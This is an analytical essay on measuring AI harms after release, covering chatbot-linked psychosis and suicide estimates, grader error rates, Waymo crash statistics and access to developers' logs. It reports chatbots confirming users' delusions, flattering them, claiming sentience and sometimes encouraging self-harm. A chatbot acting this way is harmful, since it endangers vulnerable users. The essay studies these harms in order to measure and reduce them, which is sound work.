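*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, alongside OpenAI's analysis of how people ordinarily used it. The trial recruited 2,539 people, who agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 completed it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice with personal topics, practical topics or no set topic. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

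On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the trial but socialised less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused either change. People who used it for longer were lonelier and socialised less, and the heaviest users became more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how long to use it, and those who had less contact with others at the start tended to use it more, so these results are as open to confounding as health records.

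When Phang and colleagues adjusted for time spent, participants assigned to either voice showed less loneliness, dependence and problematic use than those assigned to text. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the assigned voice may affect how long people talk, and adjusting for something the treatment changes can undo the benefit of randomisation.

In the other half of the study, automated graders searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection and dependence. Most heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never showed a given sign, while a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users could therefore hide a serious problem in a small group.

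In ordinary use, most of these signs were 3 to 10 times as common in voice conversations as in text. The trial, which assigned voice at random, found no clear difference of this kind. Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. A researcher with only the logs might have thought that voice itself caused the signs.

The paper compared its trial with its platform study but did not pool them into one estimate. Pooling would have been difficult because the trial's main outcomes were questionnaire scores, while the platform study mostly counted grader labels. Neither measured psychosis, mania or suicide, and the trial's 981 participants were far too few to reveal a rare harm. The 61% of recruits who did not complete the trial may also include some whose mental health got worse.

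### Rates in the developers' logs

Logs cover enough people to include rare events. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

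The figures count people who show signs of illness, whatever the cause. Someone whose delusions ChatGPT encouraged counts the same as someone who was already ill and whom it persuaded to see a doctor. A weekly share also doesn't show how many people are affected in a year. If the same users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would still be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be about 3.6%.

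In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic researchers Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used graders to study Claude's part in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for disempowerment, which they define as a user coming to hold false beliefs, or making judgements or taking actions that conflict with the user's own values. The graders found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. They found a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations.

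Because a conversation can have the potential for harm without injuring anyone, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and found them in 0.048% of conversations. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. The researchers consider this figure a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never return to tell the chatbot. However, it is not a rate of psychosis, since it could also include a user who wrongly becomes convinced of someone's hidden romantic feelings.

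The severe category is also sensitive to small grading errors. More than 95% of the grader's ratings were within one severity level of a human's, but moderate and severe are only one level apart. About 7,200 conversations were rated as having moderate or severe potential for distorting reality, and the 0.076% rate implies that about 1,140 of them were rated severe. If the grader had rated a tenth of the truly moderate conversations as severe, those errors would account for roughly half of the severe ratings.

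User complaints would be a poor substitute for this kind of search. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, users gave positive ratings more often than average to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment.

Graders that read one conversation at a time can also miss harm that develops across conversations. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks.

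### Why graders mislead for rare events

Even an accurate grader can produce mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose 10 in every 100,000 conversations show real signs of psychosis, and a grader has 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
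|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless conversations | 100 | 99,890 | 99,990 |
| Total | 109 | 99,891 | 100,000 |

The grader wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, but there are 10,000 times as many harmless conversations as real cases. As a result, about 92% of the flags are false, and the flagged rate is 11 times the true rate.

If the error rates are known, researchers can correct for them. Let p be the true rate, q the flagged rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The flags consist of real cases that the grader catches and harmless conversations that it gets wrong:

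q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, p = (0.00109 − 0.001) / 0.899, or about 0.0001, which is the correct rate of 10 per 100,000. But the calculation subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in the specificity changes the answer completely:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 99.88% | Below zero, which is impossible |
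| 99.90% | 10 |
| 99.92% | 32 |
| 99.95% | 66 |

Suppose staff test the grader on 10,000 conversations known to be harmless, and it wrongly flags 10. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate runs from about 48 to 184 per 100,000, so the corrected rate could be anything from zero to about 68 per 100,000. To know the false-alarm rate to within 5 per 100,000, they would need about 1.5 million harmless conversations. Running the grader on a billion more logs would not help, because the uncertainty comes from the grader's false-alarm rate.

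The same problem affects OpenAI's estimates. If its detection system wrongly flagged 0.07% of healthy users each week, false alarms alone would produce the whole figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI did not publish the system's error rates with the estimates, but it explained that a highly accurate test for a disease affecting 1 in 10,000 people may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also warned that the estimates might change materially. The true figure for suicidal thoughts could also be higher than estimated, because people can describe them in ways that a grader doesn't recognise.

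An easier solution is for people to read the flagged conversations. In the example, they would read 109 and keep 9. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did this with messages donated by 19 chatbot users. They confirmed 69 of 81 flags for suicidal thoughts and 82 of 133 for violent thoughts.

The researchers had set a strict threshold, so most of the suicide flags were correct even though such messages were rare. The 19 logs contained 391,562 messages. Even if users wrote only half of them, the 12 false flags are about 6 per 100,000 user messages. But a strict threshold also makes the grader miss more real cases. Moore and colleagues checked only 10 randomly chosen messages for each category, which is too few to show how many it missed.

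Reading unflagged conversations is an inefficient way to find missed cases. If staff read 3,000 and find none, the upper limit from the rule of three is still 100 missed cases per 100,000 conversations, ten times the true rate in the example.

Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* that developers should not try to detect psychological harm from logs, because such harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. Instead, they built graders at Microsoft to detect eight risky chatbot behaviours, such as claiming to be conscious or presenting itself as better than human company. On average, their best system found 76% of the real cases, and 86% of its flags were correct.

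Those results come from test data in which the behaviours were artificially common. If half of the test responses had contained the behaviour, the figures would imply a false-alarm rate of about 12%. At that false-alarm rate, if only 1 in 1,000 responses contained the behaviour, fewer than 1 in 100 flags would be correct. When Akpinar and colleagues applied their graders to other collections of conversations, they checked only flagged responses by hand, so they could not estimate how common the behaviours were.

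### Health records

Health records can show that a user became ill, which logs usually can't. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients* covers nearly 54,000 people who had contact with psychiatric services in one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched 10.7 million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two researchers read all 181.

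The notes suggested that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. The main problem was delusions in 11 cases, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and an eating disorder in five, with smaller numbers for mania and other conditions. The notes also mentioned 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

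Nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots, so the notes probably miss most use. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a German study, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people used chatbots for their mental health. Only 0.2% of the Danish patients had a note that mentioned a chatbot. The surveys covered other countries, and some included only people who already used chatbots, but these differences are unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, points out that even patients who mention a chatbot may not tell the doctor what they discussed with it.

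A similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States covered December 2022 to April 2026 but kept only patients with a primary diagnosis that included psychosis. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports that 73 patients had relevant notes. Three raters judged that 28 of them had AI psychosis and that 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI, but their records showed no evidence that they had talked to a chatbot. A keyword search alone would have counted these 28 patients as possibly harmed by chatbots, but people with psychosis have long had delusions about new technology.

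In 18 of the 28 cases of AI psychosis, the raters classified the chatbot as an amplifier, meaning it reinforced distorted ideas the patient already had. In 17 of the 28, the patient was having a first psychotic episode, a significantly higher share than in the other two groups. People in the early stages of psychosis may be more vulnerable to chatbots, or doctors may ask new patients more about their recent lives and so hear about chatbots more often.

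Most of the 28 cases appeared in the records after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter users. This is only weak evidence that the model contributed to them, because more than half of the study period came after the release and chatbot use was growing throughout.

### Reports, news stories and donated logs

Reports from users and their families contain details that doctors may never write down. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, collected reports through an online form from August 2025 to February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Raters with clinical experience found descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of these the chatbot had validated the person's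 beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

As with voluntary reports of drug reactions, nobody knows how many cases went unreported. Morrin and colleagues could not verify the accounts, and for only 71% of them did pairs of raters initially agree on whether delusions were present. The researchers present their results as preliminary signal detection, not as evidence of how common the harm is or what causes it.

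In most reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which could explain the timing. But the form opened that August, and people may be more likely to report recent harms.

News outlets select cases differently. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 articles about 36 cases. Among the 61 articles with enough detail, 35 (57%) described a death by suicide, compared with 2% of the Human Line Project's reports. The 57% is a share of articles, so a death is counted once for each article that describes it. Only one of the 61 articles relied on medical or police documents.

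Moore and colleagues studied donated logs of 19 users' conversations with chatbots. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of their messages. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or referred them to outside help in 56% of cases, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

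The sample contains only people who reported psychological harm, or whose families did, and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusions, so it can't show whether chatbots write such messages less often to users who stay well. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. These messages may have kept users talking, but users who were already deeply attached may both write them and talk for longer.

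### Whether the chatbot is the cause

None of these studies compares harmed users with similar people who did not use a chatbot, so some cases may be coincidences. If 3 in 10,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots, there would be 240,000 new cases a year among 800 million users. Many of those people would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they became ill, so thousands of reports could appear even if chatbots had no effect.

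The donated logs partly address this objection because they contain more than a coincidence in time. In them, chatbots endorse the same beliefs that made up the users' delusions. This makes it plausible that the chatbots contributed in those cases, but it doesn't show that the users would have stayed well without them.

Illness could also cause heavy chatbot use. Someone who is becoming manic may sleep little and spend the night typing, so the long conversations would be an early symptom. Sarma, a psychiatrist quoted in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, calls this a "chicken and egg" problem. Even if the illness came first, a chatbot could make it worse, and the Vanderbilt raters thought this usually happened. To detect that kind of harm, researchers would need to compare how severe episodes are and how long they last, as well as how many people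 fall ill.

Individual cases often have several possible causes. *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman who went to hospital with delusions about ChatGPT and recovered on antipsychotic medication. After she left, her psychiatrist stopped the antipsychotic and restarted an antidepressant and a stimulant, and she began using ChatGPT again. If a patient relapses after changes like these, doctors can't tell which change was responsible. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several factors and not the primary cause.

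The number of Danish notes that mentioned chatbots rose over time, but staff were also becoming more aware of the technology. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, accepts in Aarhus University's *New research* that this probably explains part of the increase. But he says the known cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", because staff record so few cases. As with reports of vaccine injuries, the trend can be unreliable even if the total is too low.

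The psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that what clinics and emergency departments see seems very different from what the press describes. This is compatible with the Danish results. The 38 cases amount to about one a month in a region of 1.4 million people, so most doctors there would rarely have seen one.

Researchers also disagree about how much evidence a warning requires. Østergaard believes there is already enough evidence to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness and to justify regulation. *The Parallel Consultation* concludes that the evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. A warning to a vulnerable group needs less certainty than a claim about cause, so one can reasonably accept both.

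### How common the harm is

The 38 Danish patients are 0.07% of those in the study, which happens to match OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania. The Danish figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes suggested harm from a chatbot over almost three years. OpenAI's is the share of all users who showed possible signs of illness in one week, whether or not ChatGPT had affected them. Neither is an estimate of how often chatbots cause psychosis, and an average of the two would be meaningless.

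There is good evidence that chatbots have sometimes reinforced delusions in people who became seriously ill. Researchers found this pattern in donated logs, in two hospital systems and in reports from families, which have different weaknesses as sources. The evidence about suicide is weaker, because it consists mainly of a few deaths and of conversations in which a chatbot responded badly.

Nobody knows the rate of such harm to within a factor of ten, or whether chatbots increase how many people develop psychosis or die by suicide overall. They could reduce suicides if they persuade more people to seek help than they harm. Collections of harmful cases can't show the net effect because they leave out the people who benefited.

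Researchers at UCSF and Stanford are studying patients' chat logs. If they match the logs to medical records, they could see whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms. They would still need logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well.

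## Self-driving cars: test miles, road miles and crash reports

Driverless cars are the AI product with the best counts of both exposure and harm. Waymo publishes how many miles its cars drive, and the US government requires companies to report crashes. Researchers can therefore calculate a crash rate and compare it with that of human drivers, but they can't yet calculate a similar rate for psychosis linked to chatbots.

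### How many miles are enough

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a lower rate takes 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. To measure the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so showing a lower injury rate would take about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not test-drive their cars far enough before release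 to prove them safe in terms of deaths.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a total of 170.7 million six months earlier. At that rate, Waymo probably passed 275 million in July.

This does not satisfy the RAND calculation, because the miles were not free of deaths. *Data*, a news report on Waymo's record in Phoenix, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell. Another car then hit the rider, who died. The human death rate also includes crashes that were someone else's fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

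### Evidence from before release

Before companies remove the driver, they test their cars in simulation, on closed tracks and on public roads with a trained driver who can take over. On a track, staff can stage a rare danger, such as a dummy moving out from behind a van. The results don't give a crash rate, because staff choose how often the danger occurs. Supervised driving takes place in real traffic, but the driver prevents some of the crashes researchers want to count. Developers therefore work out what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over.

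Simulation can supply far more miles, but it is useful only if the simulated traffic is realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) describes a simulator in which the other drivers make human errors at random. Researchers adjust the probability of each error until crash types occur about as often in the simulator as on real roads.

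*TeraSim* (2025) used about 6,000 simulated tests to estimate that an open-source driving program, Autoware Universe, would crash about once every 240 miles, over 2,000 times the human rate. The program received perfect information about its surroundings, so the estimate leaves out sensor errors. Such a high rate is also easy to measure. A program as good as a human driver would crash only about once in 540,000 simulated miles, so small flaws in the simulator could affect the estimate more than the program's own mistakes.

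Researchers can check a simulator against road tests before they combine the two. In an example from *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025), a car has 17 near misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.6 to 2.9. A later run of 50,000 simulations gives a rate of 2.83% with a standard error of 0.07 points. But the road tests can't rule out a bias in the simulator many times larger than that standard error. This possible bias limits what extra simulations can add, just as bias limits the value of adding health records to a small trial.

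Waymo has also simulated how its software would have handled past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In the simulations, the software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about mistakes people make, but past human crashes don't include new kinds of mistake that only software would make.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

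If engineers have good reason to think a car is safe before it goes on the road, they should need fewer road miles to confirm it. But with few or no deaths, an ordinary Bayesian estimate would depend heavily on the full prior distribution the analyst chose, as with the contrast agent. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) instead uses conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor makes one limited claim, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with it.

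The claim is that the death rate per mile is at most ε, the engineers' target, with probability θ. After n miles without a death, the assessor wants to know how confident to be that the rate is at most p, a less demanding limit. In the worst case, a car that meets the target only just meets it, and a car that misses the target has a rate just above p, where it is hardest to tell apart from an acceptable car. This gives

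confidence ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for the number of miles needed to reach confidence c gives

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

Suppose engineers aim to build a car 100 times as safe as human drivers, and the assessor is 90% sure that they have succeeded. To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs about 69 million miles without a death (ln(0.095 / 0.045) / 0.0000000108), a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor who starts out only 10% sure needs 476 million miles.

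Clean miles raise confidence much more slowly when the claim is stricter. With the 90% prior, the lower bounds on confidence are:

| Miles without a death | At least as safe as human drivers | At least ten times as safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 69 million | 95.0% | 90.6% |
| 275 million | 99.4% | 92.2% |
| 1 billion | over 99.99% | 96.0% |

A car that just missed the stricter standard would have a 93% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, so a clean record over that distance is very weak evidence that a car meets the standard. No number of clean miles can support a claim stricter than the target, because the assessor has made no claim about rates below the target.

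By the same theorem, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The size of the increase depends on a lower limit on the death rate, which the method requires and Zhao and colleagues set at one death per quadrillion miles. In the worst case, a car that meets the target has exactly that rate and would almost never be in a fatal crash, so one death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the target. With a lower limit of one death per 100 billion miles, the requirement would be about 710 million miles. The choice of limit can therefore more than double the requirement after one death, although it makes no difference when there have been no deaths.

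Software updates cause a similar problem. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count towards the new version. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version must drive about 19 million miles of its own without a death, and if only 80% sure, about 170 million. The 170 million is more than the old version needed, because the assessor has not separately claimed that the new version meets the target.

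The calculation also assumes that each mile is independent of the others, though a car may repeatedly meet the same difficult junction. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method for assessors who doubt this assumption.

The weakest part of the argument is the prior claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulations, from checks of simple backup systems that stop the car, and from the record of similar systems. But 90% confidence that a new car is 100 times as safe as a human driver is a very strong belief before road testing. Developers can limit the danger of being wrong by starting with a few cars and adding more as clean miles accumulate, an approach that *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) calls "confidence bootstrapping".

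### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo still has too few miles to compare deaths, so it compares more common outcomes. Its figures up to June 2026 cover five metropolitan areas and leave out motorways:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
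| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The first row is based on about 3 crashes, where the benchmark predicts about 58. Chance alone could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Waymo identifies these crashes from police reports and leaves some unclassified when it can't get a report in time. Even with three additional serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Companies must report much smaller crashes than human drivers usually do, so the researchers read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They kept 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% (60% to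 75%) below the human rate of 4.06. Crashes with injuries were 81% less common. None of Waymo's crashes was fatal, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1 fatal crashes over the same distance, so there was a one in three chance of seeing none even at the human rate.

The two analyses agree that Waymo's cars crash less, but their benchmarks differ greatly. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles around San Francisco, and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo multiplies its benchmark by about 1.5 to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. Most of the remaining difference is probably geographic, since Waymo gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive, while IIHS used the whole urban area.

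Waymo's adjustments are reasonable, but they affect the size of the benefit. Without the correction for unreported crashes, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Comparing all of Waymo's injury crashes, however minor, with IIHS's police-reported human rate of 1.49 still gives a reduction of about 55%, even though this comparison is deliberately unfair to Waymo. Both analyses rely on Waymo's own count of its miles.

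Critics also object that the human benchmark includes old cars and drunk or distracted drivers. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), some think the comparison mostly shows the benefits of automatic emergency braking. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this objection. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, and 92% fewer than all drivers. The study doesn't show how Waymo compares with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

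Driverless cars also often travel empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes studied and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless car had passengers, the figure was 44%, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Empty cars matter less for Waymo's overall result, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell as much as injury crashes.

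Software changes are harder to deal with. Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions to get enough data, although more than a third of those miles date from the first half of 2026. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* mentions reports that the cars have begun to drive more assertively. If a new version made serious crashes ten times as likely, we would expect only about one such crash in its first 10 million miles, or about three weeks of driving, with a one in three chance of none. Minor injuries and airbag deployments would give an earlier warning if the new version also made those more likely.

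### The federal crash-reporting order

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order applies if the automation was on within 30 seconds of the crash. It originally covered any physical contact, but a June 2025 amendment added minimum levels of property damage, so raw counts from before and after that date are not comparable.

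The order lets outsiders check a company's claims. Waymo publishes the identification number of each federal report it uses, so researchers can look for missing crashes and recount the rest. But the order doesn't require companies to report their miles. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes that IIHS judged serious enough to report to the police, but IIHS couldn't calculate a crash rate without the company's mileage. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough for continuous monitoring as fleets grow.

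Jang avoided needing mileage data by comparing types of crash. Each rear-end crash between two cars has one striking car and one struck car, so human drivers as a group are in each role equally often. Driverless cars were the striking car only 0.12 times as often as they were the struck car (0.05 to 0.23). This ratio could be misleading if driverless cars brake abruptly and cause others to hit them. For Waymo, abrupt braking seems unlikely to be the main reason for the low ratio, because IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended its cars about 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, although that estimate is imprecise.

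Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes and can leave out important facts. Among 112 crashes in which an airbag deployed, Jang found 20 descriptions that didn't mention the airbag and made the crash seem too minor to report to the police. In another 26 crashes, the recorded damage indicated that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the descriptions identified the driverless car as the striking vehicle in 7 of those 26. Jang attributes the difference to the companies' wording.

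### What Cruise left out

The most serious known omission concerned a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA described the collision but not the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits later that month, and Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for its incomplete reports.

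The crash was in the federal data from the start, so a simple count would have included it. But the data omitted what the car did after the first impact, which regulators needed to know to judge whether its software was dangerous. They could eventually establish this because the crash happened on a public street, with an injured person, emergency crews and video. When a chatbot contributes to a harm, the conversation may be the only comparable evidence, and often only the user and the developer have a copy.

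## Who holds the logs and how others could use them

To estimate how often chatbots harm people, researchers need to know how many people used one and how many of them came to harm. Private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems perform after release (Stanford HAI, *Adverse Event Reporting for AI*, 2025). Outsiders can use this information in several ways without reading everyone's conversations, but many of these methods provide cases of harm without the number of users needed to calculate a rate.

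### What the logs contain

AI companies store users' messages and uploaded files, the system's responses, and signs of dissatisfaction such as a request for a new answer, according to *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group. Logs can also include the time, the version of the AI system, refusals, and flags for breaking the company's rules. If a model reasons before it answers, the developer can store the reasoning too.

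The version is especially useful because it lets a researcher count exposure separately before and after an update. But a log rarely shows what happened to the user later or what the user intended. In Nicholas's example, someone who asks a chatbot to write an email about an unpaid debt could be a fraudster or a person with an awkward request to make. Some business customers can also have the company store nothing.

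Companies other than a model's developer also hold some of the logs. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) distinguishes the developer of a model from the company that hosts it and the company that builds an application on it. When people use the language-learning app Duolingo Max, which runs on GPT-4, Duolingo receives the usage data. People can also download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, in which case no company has a log. Even full access to the largest developers' logs would therefore miss some AI use.

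In August 2024, Nicholas knew of no major AI company that had shared chat logs with outside researchers. Developers have since published more, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimates of how often conversations show signs of psychosis or distorted beliefs. But outsiders get only the percentages and can't recount the cases.

### Why developers withhold them

The strongest reason is privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, use them as therapists and talk to them about sex. Employees paste in confidential documents. Researchers who read these conversations without permission would seriously violate users' privacy. People might also stop using chatbots in helpful ways if they expected strangers to read what they wrote.

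Developers also want to protect trade secrets, because a competitor could train its own model on their system's responses. Nicholas cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who spent only $300 to train a model on 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Using GPT-4 as the judge, they estimated that the model's answers were about 90% as good as ChatGPT's.

Logs could also damage a company's reputation or help people who sue it. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) mentions lawsuits over suicides, in which families allege that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards. If a company counted similar conversations, the families' lawyers might ask for the results, which gives the company a reason not to count them. Researchers face legal risks too, since the logs may contain illegal sexual images that users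 generated.

These reasons apply mainly to the conversations. A developer can publish how many people used each model version in a month without revealing anything about any individual user, though it might still object that the figures would help competitors.

### Whether developers should do the analysis

Developers are in some ways the best people to study their own logs. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, note that a company knows when it changed its product, can quickly gather more data and can fix what it finds. OpenAI, for example, withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o about a week after releasing it. If the developer does the analysis, private conversations also stay with a company that already has them.

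But the company then decides what counts as harm, whether to look for it and whether to publish the result. GlaxoSmithKline and Merck had similar control over their drug trials, and outsiders had to wait years for the data. Nicholas warns that transparency reports, in which companies describe their own practices, can turn into marketing.

The GPT-4o case also supports the critics, because users' complaints on Twitter helped OpenAI notice the problem. Dai and colleagues contrast this with Reddit posts in which people described relatives with "spiritual delusions" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused. Some of these crises had lasted for weeks, but the posts had led to no comparable public response by June 2025. Complaints about excessive flattery spread quickly because it affected almost everyone and made for funny posts. A serious harm to a few people may attract much less attention.

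Even careful estimates by developers may be impossible to pool. OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users, and Anthropic found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations. These figures measure different problems in different units. If each user had six conversations a week, all with the same risk, Anthropic's rate would mean that about 0.46% of users had at least one such conversation each week. Developers could keep doing the counting, but someone else would need to set common definitions and check the results.

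### Six routes to the data

Nicholas discusses several ways to give researchers access. They differ greatly in what a pooled study could estimate:

| Route | What researchers get | What they could estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own reports | Finished totals or percentages | Rates of whatever the developer chose to count | Outsiders can't check or redo the analysis |
| Secure rooms | Analyses of individual records | Adjusted rates, including rates of illness if someone adds health records | Greatest risk to privacy |
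| Queries to the developer | Cases and exposure for each group | Rates across several developers | Researchers can't read the conversations |
| Differential privacy | Totals with random noise added | Rates in large groups | Noise can hide rare harms |
| Donated data | Full conversations from volunteers | The order of events in a volunteer's history | Volunteers are not typical users |
| Public conversation sets | Older conversations | How a model responds to those prompts | No information on later harm |

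**Developers' reports** are more useful if outside experts choose the questions. If someone falls seriously ill after following a chatbot's advice, health officials might ask how often people use the chatbot to diagnose the same disease. But as Nicholas points out, the developer may not be able to tell people who are ill from those who are curious or want to test the chatbot after reading the news.

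**Secure rooms**, also called data clean rooms, are monitored computer systems in which researchers can analyse records without taking them away. They are the most promising way to link the logs to health records, because someone could match the two inside the room and release only the results.

Linkage can make a study far more powerful. Suppose 3 in 10,000 people develop psychosis each year, and a chatbot raises the risk by 20% among its users. With linked records, researchers could compare users with non-users. They would need about 1.4 million person-years in each group for 80% power. Without linkage, they might have to compare a region where 10% of people use the chatbot with a similar region where nobody does. The overall risk in the first region would be only 2% higher, and detecting that would take about 130 million person-years in each region. A small difference between the regions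 in drug use or access to doctors could also hide or imitate the effect.

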